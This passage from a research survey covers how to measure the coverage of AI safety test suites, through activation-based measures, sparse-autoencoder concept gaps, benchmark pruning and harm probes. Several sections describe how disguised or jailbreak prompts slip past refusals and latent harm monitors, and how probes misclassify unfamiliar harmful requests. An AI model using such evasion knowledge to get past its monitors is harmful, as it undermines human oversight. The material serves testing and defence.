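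The evidence that successful attacks raise coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts do is weaker. For Vicuna on SORRY-Bench, attacks raised RACC by 7.63 percent and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62 percent. In a later experiment with the same settings, the figures were 10.20 and 5.76 percent. Another experiment varied the thresholds and the numbers of bins and clusters. At the default settings, attacks raised coverage less than ordinary harmful prompts did in 10 of 12 comparisons, although the paper's text says that attacks consistently raised it more.

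RACC coverage increased with the range of harms in a suite. In suites of 100 prompts, it was 21 percent higher for five categories of harm than for two, and 52 percent higher for ten. The average for neuron coverage was 4 percent lower for five categories than for two, and 1 percent higher for ten.

#### The expected ordering is an assumption

Wei and colleagues judged these results against a ranking of the suites that they wrote down in advance. They expected successful attacks to add the most coverage, followed by additional harmful prompts, and rewordings and harmless prompts to add almost nothing. The ranking follows from their three aims for the measure. Yuan and colleagues similarly assumed an ordering for suites of images. This kind of experiment can show that RACC does what its designers intended, but not that a suite with higher coverage finds more failures.

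The assumption conflicts with other testers' findings on rewordings. All 19 failures that Moshood and colleagues confirmed came from rewordings of requests that the model had refused. A tester who discarded rewordings because they add little coverage could discard those prompts.

A similar problem arises when a model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one. Suppose someone disguises a harmful request so well that the model's activations look like those for an ordinary question, and the model answers it. The request then adds almost nothing to RACC coverage, just as an ordinary question would. The mistake that causes the failure therefore also removes the tester's reason to include the prompt.

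This is more likely for kinds of harm missing from the calibration set, since directions found in one set of harmful prompts may not respond to others. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories at a time and then scored suites of 100 harmful prompts. Suites from two other categories scored 25 percent lower than suites from the calibration categories. This supports their claim that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on, but it also means that a tester who forgets a category when choosing the calibration prompts will get less credit for testing it.

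### Using coverage to choose what to run first

A tester who can't afford to run every prompt can use RACC to rank them. Wei and colleagues made pools in which half the prompts were useful, meaning harmful and not rewordings. They divided the pools into batches and ranked the batches by how much coverage each would add. In the SORRY-Bench pools, the first half of RACC's ranking contained 70 percent of the useful prompts. The first half of the neuron measures' rankings contained 25 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent a random order would average. On OR-Bench, the figures were 67 percent for RACC and 38 percent for the neuron measures. This experiment shares the assumptions of the last one because it uses this definition of useful prompts.

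The other ranking experiment is more informative because it counts successful attacks. In each pool, 70 percent of the attack prompts had failed to make the model misbehave. Halfway through the ranking, RACC had found an average of 110 successful attacks from 37 of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, compared with 89 from 33 for the neuron measures. The advantage varied by model. For Llama 2, RACC found 81 successful attacks and the neuron measures found 72.

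Finding failures sooner is useful when a tester might run out of money, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether coverage can show when it is safe to stop. They also used small, fairly old models. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and they leave open whether RACC works on much larger ones. An outside tester can't compute RACC for a commercial model whose activations are private.

### Competency Gaps

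Someone must choose harmful prompts before RACC can find directions. Competency Gaps, which Bohacek and colleagues introduced in December 2025 and revised in 2026, instead starts from a ready-made dictionary of concepts. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations.

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

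z = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty for having many non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z therefore tends to specialize in something that occurs in only some texts. These entries are the features, or concepts, and the autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 of them. To name a concept, another language model generates a short description from the passages that activate it most strongly.

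Bohacek and colleagues run every item of a benchmark through the model and its autoencoder. For each item i and concept c, they average the concept's activation over the item's tokens to get a score s(c, i), so that long items don't count for more than short ones. The coverage of concept c in benchmark b is

coverage(b, c) = (sum of s(c, i) over all items i in b) / (average of this sum over all concepts)

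Suppose a dictionary has three concepts whose sums are 6, 2.99 and 0.01. Dividing each sum by their average, 3, gives coverages of 2, about 1 and about 0.003. For a group of benchmarks, the method averages each concept's coverage over all of them and lists the concept as missing if the result is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. At about 0.003, the third concept would be listed as missing.

#### What the benchmarks left out

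Bohacek and colleagues applied this to ten benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and found 314 missing concepts, about 1 percent of the dictionary. The missing concepts included the assistant explaining its limitations, the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance. Individually, nine of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30 percent of the concepts.

The ten benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they unsurprisingly seldom activate concepts related to an assistant setting limits. Still, the method detected this gap without anyone specifying it in advance. A safety team could run it on its own suite to list possible omissions, using little more compute than it takes to pass each prompt through the model.

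Many of the concepts in a dictionary may be irrelevant to a given benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge whether each concept was relevant to each benchmark, meaning that activating it could plausibly affect accuracy. With the Llama dictionary, the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9 percent for WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, to 34.5 percent for Vectara, a test of factual accuracy. The share also depends on the dictionary. For Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, it was 31 percent with the Llama dictionary and 53 percent with one for Gemma 2 2B. Knowing that a suite covers 90 percent of a dictionary is therefore of little use until someone has removed the irrelevant concepts.

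The method scores concepts one at a time, as neuron coverage does with neurons, so a test suite can score high and still miss combinations of concepts. In the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Bohacek and colleagues noticed that the concepts for Cuba and for military conflict almost never appeared together. A search confirmed that the benchmark has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. A dictionary of 65,000 concepts has about 2.1 billion pairs, too many to check, so a tester has to guess which ones matter.

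#### From a gap to a failure

Competency Gaps also estimates how well a model performs on each concept by averaging its scores on the test items, with more weight on items that activate the concept strongly. In Qwen3-4B, a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names" had a low score. Bohacek and colleagues then tested the model on a logic puzzle about two people. It solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 runs when the people were unnamed, and in 3 of 10 when they were named Omar and Mahmoud.

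A tester would want the method to find cases like this. Sorting prompts by logic topic would probably have put both versions in the same class, and one test of the nameless version would most likely have passed. The evidence is weak because it comes from ten runs of each prompt, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

The same averaging makes the method poor at finding rare failures. The method counts a concept as a gap in the model only if its weighted score is close to zero. A model that refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests about a topic and answered the other would score about 0.99 on that topic.

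### How much a dictionary leaves out

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that Competency Gaps can't detect concepts missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, whether because the model doesn't represent them or because the autoencoder failed to learn them. A report that finds no gaps could mean that the suite is thorough or that the dictionary is missing the same concepts as the suite.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check a dictionary against a complete list of them. Developers rely instead on indirect measures of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these measures and found two unreliable at their usual settings. On some versions of these two tests, an autoencoder's score fell during training, which would make a barely trained dictionary look better than a finished one.

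Chanin also trained four variants of one type of autoencoder, three times each from different random starting points. On several of the measures, a different variant scored best each time. Chanin was testing the measures and didn't compare the dictionaries concept by concept, but a tester choosing between two similar dictionaries can't rely on most of these scores to pick the more complete one.

Part of the audit used artificial activations built from 16,384 features that Chanin had chosen. The autoencoders had room for only 4,096, so they couldn't give each feature its own entry. Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the most frequent ones. If dictionaries for real models work the same way, the concepts they leave out will tend to be rare, and a tester may need one of them to notice an unusual kind of harm.

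Evidence is mixed on whether training an autoencoder again produces the same concepts. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". They repeated their Llama analysis with Gemma's activations and dictionary and found similar themes among the best and worst concepts, but the individual concepts didn't match one to one. For example, Llama's dictionary has a concept for explaining how long something takes, while the closest concept in Gemma's covers dates and sequences of numbers in general. Agreement on themes is enough for someone looking for ideas about what to test, but not for calculating a coverage percentage, because changing the dictionary changes both the number of targets and what counts as reaching one.

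### Shortening a benchmark without changing the ranking

RACC and Competency Gaps try to show what a test suite contains, while researchers who shorten benchmarks mostly want to preserve models' scores or rankings.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present EssenceBench in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*. The method starts from past results showing which test items each language model got right. It removes an item if its text closely resembles that of an earlier item, or if mostly the same models get both items right. A genetic algorithm then searches for a small set of items from which a statistical model can predict each language model's score on the full test. The search combines good sets, changes a few items at random, and keeps the sets with the smallest prediction errors.

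A small subset of a benchmark can predict a model's full score well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 200 items chosen by EssenceBench predicted the full score with a typical error of 0.86 percentage points. An earlier method, MetaBench, had an error of 0.96 points with 500 items. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 10,000 items, 400 items were enough to keep every model within 5 percent of its original place in the ranking.

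In *Consistent and Distinctive*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) use only the text of the prompts. A separate embedding model turns each prompt into a vector. An algorithm then links some of the prompts in a network and looks for the largest set in which no two are linked. Across four benchmarks and 66 models, this removed 25 to 48 percent of the prompts on average at the higher thresholds. At a setting that removed 37 to 45 percent, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.992 with the old one.

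Kjorvezir and colleagues describe the selected prompts as a diverse set with near-duplicates removed, but their formula links two prompts when the distance between them is at or above the threshold. A set without links therefore contains only prompts that are fairly close to each other. Their description would be correct if the links joined similar prompts, but then the average set would shrink as the threshold rose. Instead, it grows from 70 prompts at the lowest threshold to 593 at the highest, as the formula implies. The method therefore seems to drop unusual prompts and keep a large group of similar ones, yet the ranking barely changes.

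#### Why rare failures disappear

None of the benchmarks in either study tests safety. Even if they did, a shortened suite that ranks models in the same order could miss dangerous failures. Suppose model A fails 3 of 1,000 safety prompts and model B fails 40. A shortened suite of 600 prompts that keeps 24 of B's failures and none of A's still ranks A first, but A appears to have no dangerous failures.

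Removing 400 prompts at random would lose all three of A's failures about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of them 78 percent of the time. A method that drops unusual prompts could do worse if those are the prompts that cause failures.

Before their search begins, Wang and colleagues follow MetaBench in discarding items on which results hardly vary between models. This makes the problem worse for safety testing. If a share p of models pass an item, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them pass but only 0.0099 when 99 out of 100 do. An item that almost every model gets right does little to rank them, so discarding it makes sense for a leaderboard. In a safety suite, however, such an item might be a dangerous request that one model in a hundred answers.

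The rule for removing duplicates has a similar weakness. If each past model either passed both of two prompts or failed both, the results give no reason to keep both prompts. But a new model with different training may refuse one and answer the other. Kjorvezir and colleagues cite a 2026 warning by Zhang and coauthors that predictions from a subset get worse for the strongest models, which are more capable than any model in the past results.

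A safety team could keep every prompt that any earlier model has failed, however little it affects the ranking, to catch old failures if they come back. But prompts that every model has passed so far have zero variance, so they would still be removed first.

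## How a model's own grouping can hide its failures

Methods that preserve a ranking miss rare failures because those failures barely affect it. Grouping inputs by how the model treats them can hide common failures too, if the model computes nearly the same thing for an input it gets wrong as for one it gets right. Experiments on image classifiers, image encoders, sequence models and detectors of harmful prompts show several ways this happens.

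### Classifiers that ignore what matters

The most extreme examples are images that look completely different but get identical scores. Jacobsen and colleagues produced them with an invertible network, in which every final vector of activations corresponds to exactly one image. The network's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 29.5 percent, close to those of the well-known ordinary networks VGG-19 (28.7 percent) and ResNet-18 (30.4 percent).

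The network's final vector has as many numbers as the image. A thousand of them are the scores for the categories, z_s, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from one image, A, and the remaining numbers from another, B, and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The new image x looks like B but gets exactly the same 1,000 scores as A, so the network gives it the same answer as A with the same confidence. The scores of almost any image could be combined with the content of any other in this way.

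Different images that produce the same activations in a model are called metamers, a term from the study of colour vision for lights that differ physically but look the same. A tester can use metamers to sample directly from a group of inputs the model treats alike. The tester picks an input that passed, generates others with the same activations, and asks people for the correct output for each. If the answers for different inputs are incompatible, the model must fail on at least one of those inputs.

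A tester can't run an ordinary network backwards, but can adjust an image's pixels step by step until the network's scores for it approach those for another image. Jacobsen and colleagues did this with ResNet-152 and found the same kind of failure, although the scores matched only approximately. The search is harder with prompts because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never have identical vectors at the last token, so the tester would have to settle for near matches.

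In the invertible network, the missing information is still in z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this on the artificial task of distinguishing points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. Their classifier was 100 percent accurate, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on z_n, didn't have this weakness. Classes based on the scores would therefore merge points that classes based on the whole vector would separate.

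They trace the problem to the standard training objective. Let y be the correct label, and let I(y; x) be the amount of information that x gives about y. Because the network is invertible, this information splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The first part is the information about the label in the scores, and the second is the information added by the other numbers, z_n. Standard training increases the first part but doesn't penalize a network for leaving information about the label in z_n. If a few features predict the labels well on the training data, training does little to make the network use any others. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict the label from z_n while the main network learns to prevent that prediction.

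These experiments show that even 1,000 matching scores are poor evidence that two inputs require the same answer. But users are unlikely to send metamers by accident, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary inputs share a class with very different ones.

### Training that makes a model ignore too much

Developers often train a classifier to ignore small changes to its input, because attackers exploit them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this training can also teach a classifier to ignore changes that matter. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a robust classifier still labels it a 3.

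To create such images, the researchers looked for the training image of a different digit that was closest to the original after small rotations and shifts. They then altered the original to resemble it. In one version, they changed only a few pixels. In another, they could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people labelled the results. With the limit at 0.4, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 of 100 images. Labellers reached that level of agreement on 88 percent of the images that one of the researchers had altered by hand.

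The table shows how often several classifiers agreed with people on automatically altered images that people labelled as a new digit. Some changes were larger than those a classifier's defence was designed for, or were of a different kind.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
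| Trained against changes of limited total size | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Another classifier came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for at least 87 percent of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 percent of the time. People had changed their label for about 37 of these images, so always repeating the original label would have done about as well. On the hand-altered images, the classifier matched people's labels 12 percent of the time. The proof still holds because it defines the correct label as the label of the original image.

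A tester who merges all inputs within some tolerance also assumes that small differences never change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that makes this assumption safe is as hard as solving the original task. Suppose that, by some distance, every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any with a different one. Anyone with one example of each label could then classify a new input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

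Robust training may have the opposite effect on internal representations. In a 2019 study cited by Tramèr and colleagues, Engstrom and coauthors found it hard to make two images with different correct labels but similar representations in a robust classifier. Such pairs are common in ordinary classifiers. Robust training might therefore make classes of inputs based on a model's answers worse while improving those based on its activations.

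### Pictures that an encoder confuses

Many models that answer questions about pictures use a separate network, called an encoder, to turn each picture into vectors for a language model. If the encoder gives two pictures nearly the same vectors, the language model may be unable to tell the pictures apart. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs that CLIP encodes this way. CLIP is a widely used encoder that learned to match pictures with captions.

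Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs whose vectors are very similar in CLIP (a cosine similarity above 0.95) but not in DINOv2 (below 0.6), an encoder trained only on images. They inspected these pairs and wrote questions about details that CLIP had missed, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both pictures, which would happen 25 percent of the time by random guessing. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. Treating the two pictures alike would explain scores below chance. A model that gives the same answer for a dog facing left and a dog facing right gets only one picture right in each pair, so it scores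 zero.

Larger encoders helped only a little. On a related test in which encoders match pictures with captions, the original CLIP got 19 percent of pairs right. An encoder twelve times larger got 33 percent, and the best, about twice the size of the original, got 39 percent. Of nine kinds of visual detail, size and training data helped only with colour and condition.

#### Is the encoder to blame?

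Li, Koh and Du (2024) dispute this explanation in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. They converted the MMVP questions into a test of matching pictures with captions, and CLIP got 14 percent of pairs right. LLaVA-1.5, which connects the same unchanged encoder to a language model, got 36 percent, and another model built on the same encoder got 50 percent. The encoder must therefore preserve some of the details that CLIP seemed to miss.

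CLIP summarizes a whole picture in one vector, but its encoder also produces 576 vectors for small patches of the picture. Tong and colleagues compared only the summary vectors, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA to use the summary vector alone and tested it on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether one object is left or right of another. Its score on one set of pairs fell from 69 to 9 percent.

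A tester who groups pictures by a summary vector can put pictures in the same group even when the model gives different answers for them. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA into an encoder that produces a single vector for a picture and a question together. The encoder got 95 percent of the left-and-right pairs correct with the question and none without it. To group inputs for such a model, a tester would need to compute the vector from both the picture and the question.

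Newer models do much better. Wizwand's *vision understanding* leaderboard lists GPT-5, released in 2025, at 86.33 percent on MMVP. This is probably the share of questions answered correctly, not the share of pairs, because it matches 259 out of 300 questions but no whole number of pairs. If so, GPT-5 got both answers right for between 73 and 86 percent of the pairs. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests a different and wider range of weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35, 60 and 60 percent on three groups of tasks, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66, 82 and 84 percent.

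Neither benchmark shows how often ordinary pictures cause these failures, because the designers chose difficult cases. For MMVP, Tong and colleagues needed a second encoder to find the pairs. CLIP's summary vectors for the two pictures in each pair are nearly identical, so someone using those vectors to remove duplicates from a test suite would drop one of the pictures.

### Situations that a sequence model confuses

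A model that works through a task step by step needs to keep track of its situation. A taxi can reach the same intersection by different routes, and similar routes can end at different intersections. Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, two histories belong in the same group if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. For a taxi, these are histories that share a current intersection and a destination.

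*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to compare a model's grouping with the true one. Earlier researchers checked whether the next step a model predicts is valid, but this test can be far too easy. Suppose two players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and the only invalid move is to choose a full column. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99 percent of positions. Two boards with different numbers of discs may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before one allows a move that the other doesn't.

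Vafa and colleagues therefore check longer continuations in two ways:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same situation. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different situations. It finds the shortest continuations that are valid after the first but not the second, and measures what share of them the model also accepts only after the first. This share is the model's recall.

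A model accepts a continuation if it gives each step a probability above 1 percent. It fails the compression test if it splits a situation that should be one class, and it fails the distinction test if it merges situations that should be separate.

Researchers trained three models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and the third from random walks. They then introduced detours by occasionally replacing a model's chosen turn with a random valid one.

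| Result | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn valid | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |

On trips it hadn't seen in training, the first model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time, so a test suite of ordinary trips would have made it look excellent. But it missed four-fifths of the continuations that distinguish one situation from another, and it failed most of the time when detours took it off its usual routes.

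The model trained on random walks distinguished almost all situations and handled detours well, even though it failed the compression test half the time. In these three models, merging different situations did more damage than splitting identical ones. Splitting still matters to a tester, because a model that passes a test after one history may fail it after another history that leads to the same situation.

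Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in general language models tested on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but it scored only 21 percent on compression and 56 percent on distinction recall. The models they tested are now old. The tests also require a complete set of rules that determine which continuations are valid. Such rules exist for street maps and board games but not for conversations.

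### Harm directions that miss unfamiliar requests

A tester of a chat assistant might instead group prompts by how harmful they appear in the model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's vector and tested them on collections of prompts that they hadn't used in training. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with two different sources of harmful training prompts:

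| Test prompts | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collections | 99.5% correct | 99.4% correct |
| Harmful, from AdvBench | 41.7% | 15.2% |
| Harmful, from HarmBench | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| Harmless, from Dolly | 86.0% | 94.2% |

Across seven models, the probes classified between 0 and 30.5 percent of the HarmBench prompts as harmful. Grouping prompts by such a probe's output would put most of these harmful requests with the harmless ones.

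To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts labelled most of the harmless versions as harmful. For Llama and AdvBench, they got only 20.6 percent right, but 96 percent after a rewording that removed the typical phrasing of harmful requests. The probes had apparently learned to recognize the phrasing more than the harm. If inputs are grouped by that phrasing, the bread and bomb questions fall in the same class, so a tester who tries only the bread question also records a pass for the bomb question.

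The probe's failure on unfamiliar prompts may come partly from its threshold for calling a prompt harmful. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) measured how well probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For Llama, a probe that hadn't trained on HarmBench scored a harmful HarmBench prompt above a random harmless prompt about 81 percent of the time. David and Fomin used different training data from Wang and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

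Adding an instruction to classify the message raised that figure to 91 percent. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The average gain over nine collections was about four points for Llama, three for Gemma and less than one for Qwen. An instruction only to read carefully barely changed Llama's average, but it lowered the figure on one collection from 83 to 63 percent. The text a tester adds before reading the activations can therefore change how the same prompts are grouped.

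Other recent results are mixed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 percent on three benchmarks (F1 combines missed harms and false alarms), and concludes that a linear boundary can separate harmful from harmless content in Llama's activations. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on a single vector from that model would need only about 4,000, so the scores don't show that a linear boundary is enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes kept about the same accuracy on later versions of a model, even though the harm direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

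#### When the harm signal follows the refusal

Even a probe that detects harm well may be measuring whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a probe's score s for a prompt x as a mixture:

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + error

J is a judgement of the request itself, and P is the model's tendency to refuse it. If b is large, a disguise that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, so the probe rates the request as harmless for the same reason that the model answers it.

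To test whether a score reflects only the prompt or the model's refusals as well, Mishra and colleagues compared 15 models on prompts that some refused and others answered. A score that reflects only the prompt can't match both models' behavior when one refuses and the other answers. Scores taken at the end of the user's request were largely independent of each model's refusals, while scores taken just before the reply tracked them.

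Neither position was satisfactory. At the end of the request, the signal weakened when the researchers reworded prompts or added jailbreak text. In every model, the best-known method, Latent Guard, ranked harm less accurately than a simple classifier that counts words. Just before the reply, the activations identified 44 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 32 percent for the model's own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But part of this gain came from refusals worded in ways the automatic check didn't recognize.

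Mishra and colleagues also cite two 2026 results relevant to test classes. Schwarz found that probes were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on the same topic, with ranking scores of 59 to 69 percent. Ball and coauthors found that effective jailbreaks suppress a model's representation of harm, which supports the earlier worry that a well-disguised request might add no more coverage under RACC than an ordinary question.

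### Information that a model has but doesn't use

These results don't mean that activations are useless for forming classes. A model may represent a difference that doesn't show in its answer.

Researchers have often found such differences. Vafa and colleagues trained a probe to read a taxi's current intersection from each model's last layer. It was right at least 91 percent of the time, even for the two models that failed after detours. Mishra and colleagues cite several studies, including Azaria and Mitchell (2023), that used a model's activations to determine whether a statement was true even when the model hadn't said so. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the harmful ones, although the probes had missed most of the unfamiliar ones.

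Models that handle pictures show the same gap. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The complete models did much worse, sometimes little better than chance, even though the visual information remained accessible throughout the model. Retraining the language model, rather than the encoder, gave the largest improvement. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy without training by highlighting the parts of the picture that the model's deeper layers had already singled out. Language models can also make up for a weak encoder, according to *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025).

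Grouping inputs by their activations in a middle layer could help a tester, because it may separate an image where the model missed a truck from images of empty roads that get the same answer.

However, a probe's success doesn't guarantee that clusters will separate the same inputs. A probe is trained to detect a particular difference, while a clustering algorithm groups inputs mainly by their largest differences. Suppose two questions about medicine doses differ by 1 along a direction that indicates danger. If other questions differ from them by 10 in directions that reflect topic and style, the algorithm will probably put the two dose questions in the same cluster. The tester could give the danger direction more weight, but finding that direction requires labelled examples, and it may not capture unfamiliar kinds of danger.

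### When to expect hidden failures

The risk depends on which part of the model defines the classes. Each row below describes a case where a failing input is likely to share a class with a passing one.

| Source of the classes | Inputs likely to be merged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | Inputs that differ in something the classifier ignores | Metamers made by Jacobsen and colleagues |
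| Answers of a model trained to ignore small changes | Inputs with a small difference that changes the correct answer | Altered digits labelled by people for Tramèr and colleagues |
| One summary vector | Inputs that differ in details stored in other vectors | The left-and-right test by Li and colleagues |
| The next valid step | Situations that differ only several steps later | The column game described by Vafa and colleagues |
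| A probe trained on known harmful prompts | Harmless prompts and unfamiliar harmful ones | Tests on new collections by Wang and colleagues |
| Activations just before the reply | Harmless requests and harmful ones the model is willing to answer | The comparison of 15 models by Mishra and colleagues |

Reading more layers or token positions can help when the model represents a difference without using it, but not when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a model has never learned that two drugs are dangerous together. Its activations for a question about them will still differ from those for a question about a safe combination, because the drug names differ. But nothing in the activations will mark one combination as dangerous, so the tester has to get that information elsewhere.

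## Finding and splitting classes that mix passes with failures

Some of the classes a tester takes from a model will probably mix passes with failures. The tester can find many of these mixed classes with an audit that compares the model's classes with information from outside the model. The four steps below use a specification, another measure of similarity, new test results and real users' requests.

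### Step 1: List the empty cells

The tester first crosses the model's classes with categories from the specification, as in the example of the thousand prompts, and lists the cells that contain no prompts. Suppose the activations give 20 classes, and a safety team has ten topics, each divided into requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. That makes 20 categories and 400 cells. If the suite has prompts in 150 of them, somebody has to look at the other 250.

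Many cells will be empty because the combination makes little sense, such as a class of spreadsheet questions crossed with self-harm. To check a cell, the tester can write a prompt for it and run the model on it to see which class the prompt falls into. The most important cells to fill are the "should refuse" cells of classes where the model has answered every prompt so far, because a well-disguised harmful request could fall there.

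If the specification is too coarse, an outside encoder can supply the second partition. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl train a separate network to compress each image to d numbers. They divide each number's range into k sections with equal shares of the training images, which makes k^d cells. When k is 10, there are 100 cells if d is 2 and ten billion if d is 10, so d has to stay small.

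Byun and colleagues argue that a measure based only on the tested network can miss functions the network lacks. For instance, a network that never learned to recognize snow has no neuron for it, so the measure can't reveal that a test suite leaves out snow. In experiments on nine image models, their own measure produced suites that better matched the expected mix of inputs and were almost as good at revealing failures as suites built from the network's neurons.

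### Step 2: Look for members that don't belong together

Next, the tester searches each class for inputs that another measure places far apart. A class of 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs, which a sentence-embedding model can compare with little compute, and the tester runs the model under test on the most distant pair. The tester can also run a second language model on the class and pick one prompt it refuses and one it answers, or ask a person to read the class. Tong and colleagues used a second encoder in this kind of search to find the pictures that CLIP confuses.

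A large distance between two inputs is a reason to run a test, but it doesn't show that they need different answers. The same question in English and in Finnish may be far apart and need the same answer. Questions about a safe and a dangerous dose may be close together in both models, even though they need different answers.

#### Groups of known errors

A tester who already has graded results can use them to look for groups of errors with something in common. Researchers call this slice discovery. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the final hidden layer of the tested model. Their method gives each input a weight

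k = max(1 − τ · (distance from μ)², 0)

where μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls its width. It then adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average error as large as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum, such as 2 percent of the images. Without the minimum, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst error.

On a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, one spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. By contrast, the individual reviews with the largest errors were mostly mislabeled. On a face classifier, the spotlights found groups that included side views, young children and Black faces in poor light.

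*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead embeds inputs with an outside encoder such as CLIP. It clusters them by embedding, correct label and the tested model's prediction together, so errors of the same kind tend to share a cluster. It then picks a phrase to describe each cluster. In 1,235 experiments with a known group of errors, Domino found the group in 36 percent, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

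Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the clustering method fixed and changed only the representation. They measured how many of the ten most typical members of a cluster belonged to the known group. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, two outside encoders beat the network's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from a misleading correlation. A network that has learned to recognize birds by the sky behind them must represent the sky, so its activations help to group the resulting errors. A network that has seen few examples of a rare kind of image may not represent what distinguishes those images. The model's own classes are therefore better for finding failures where it relies on the wrong feature than failures where it never learned the right one.

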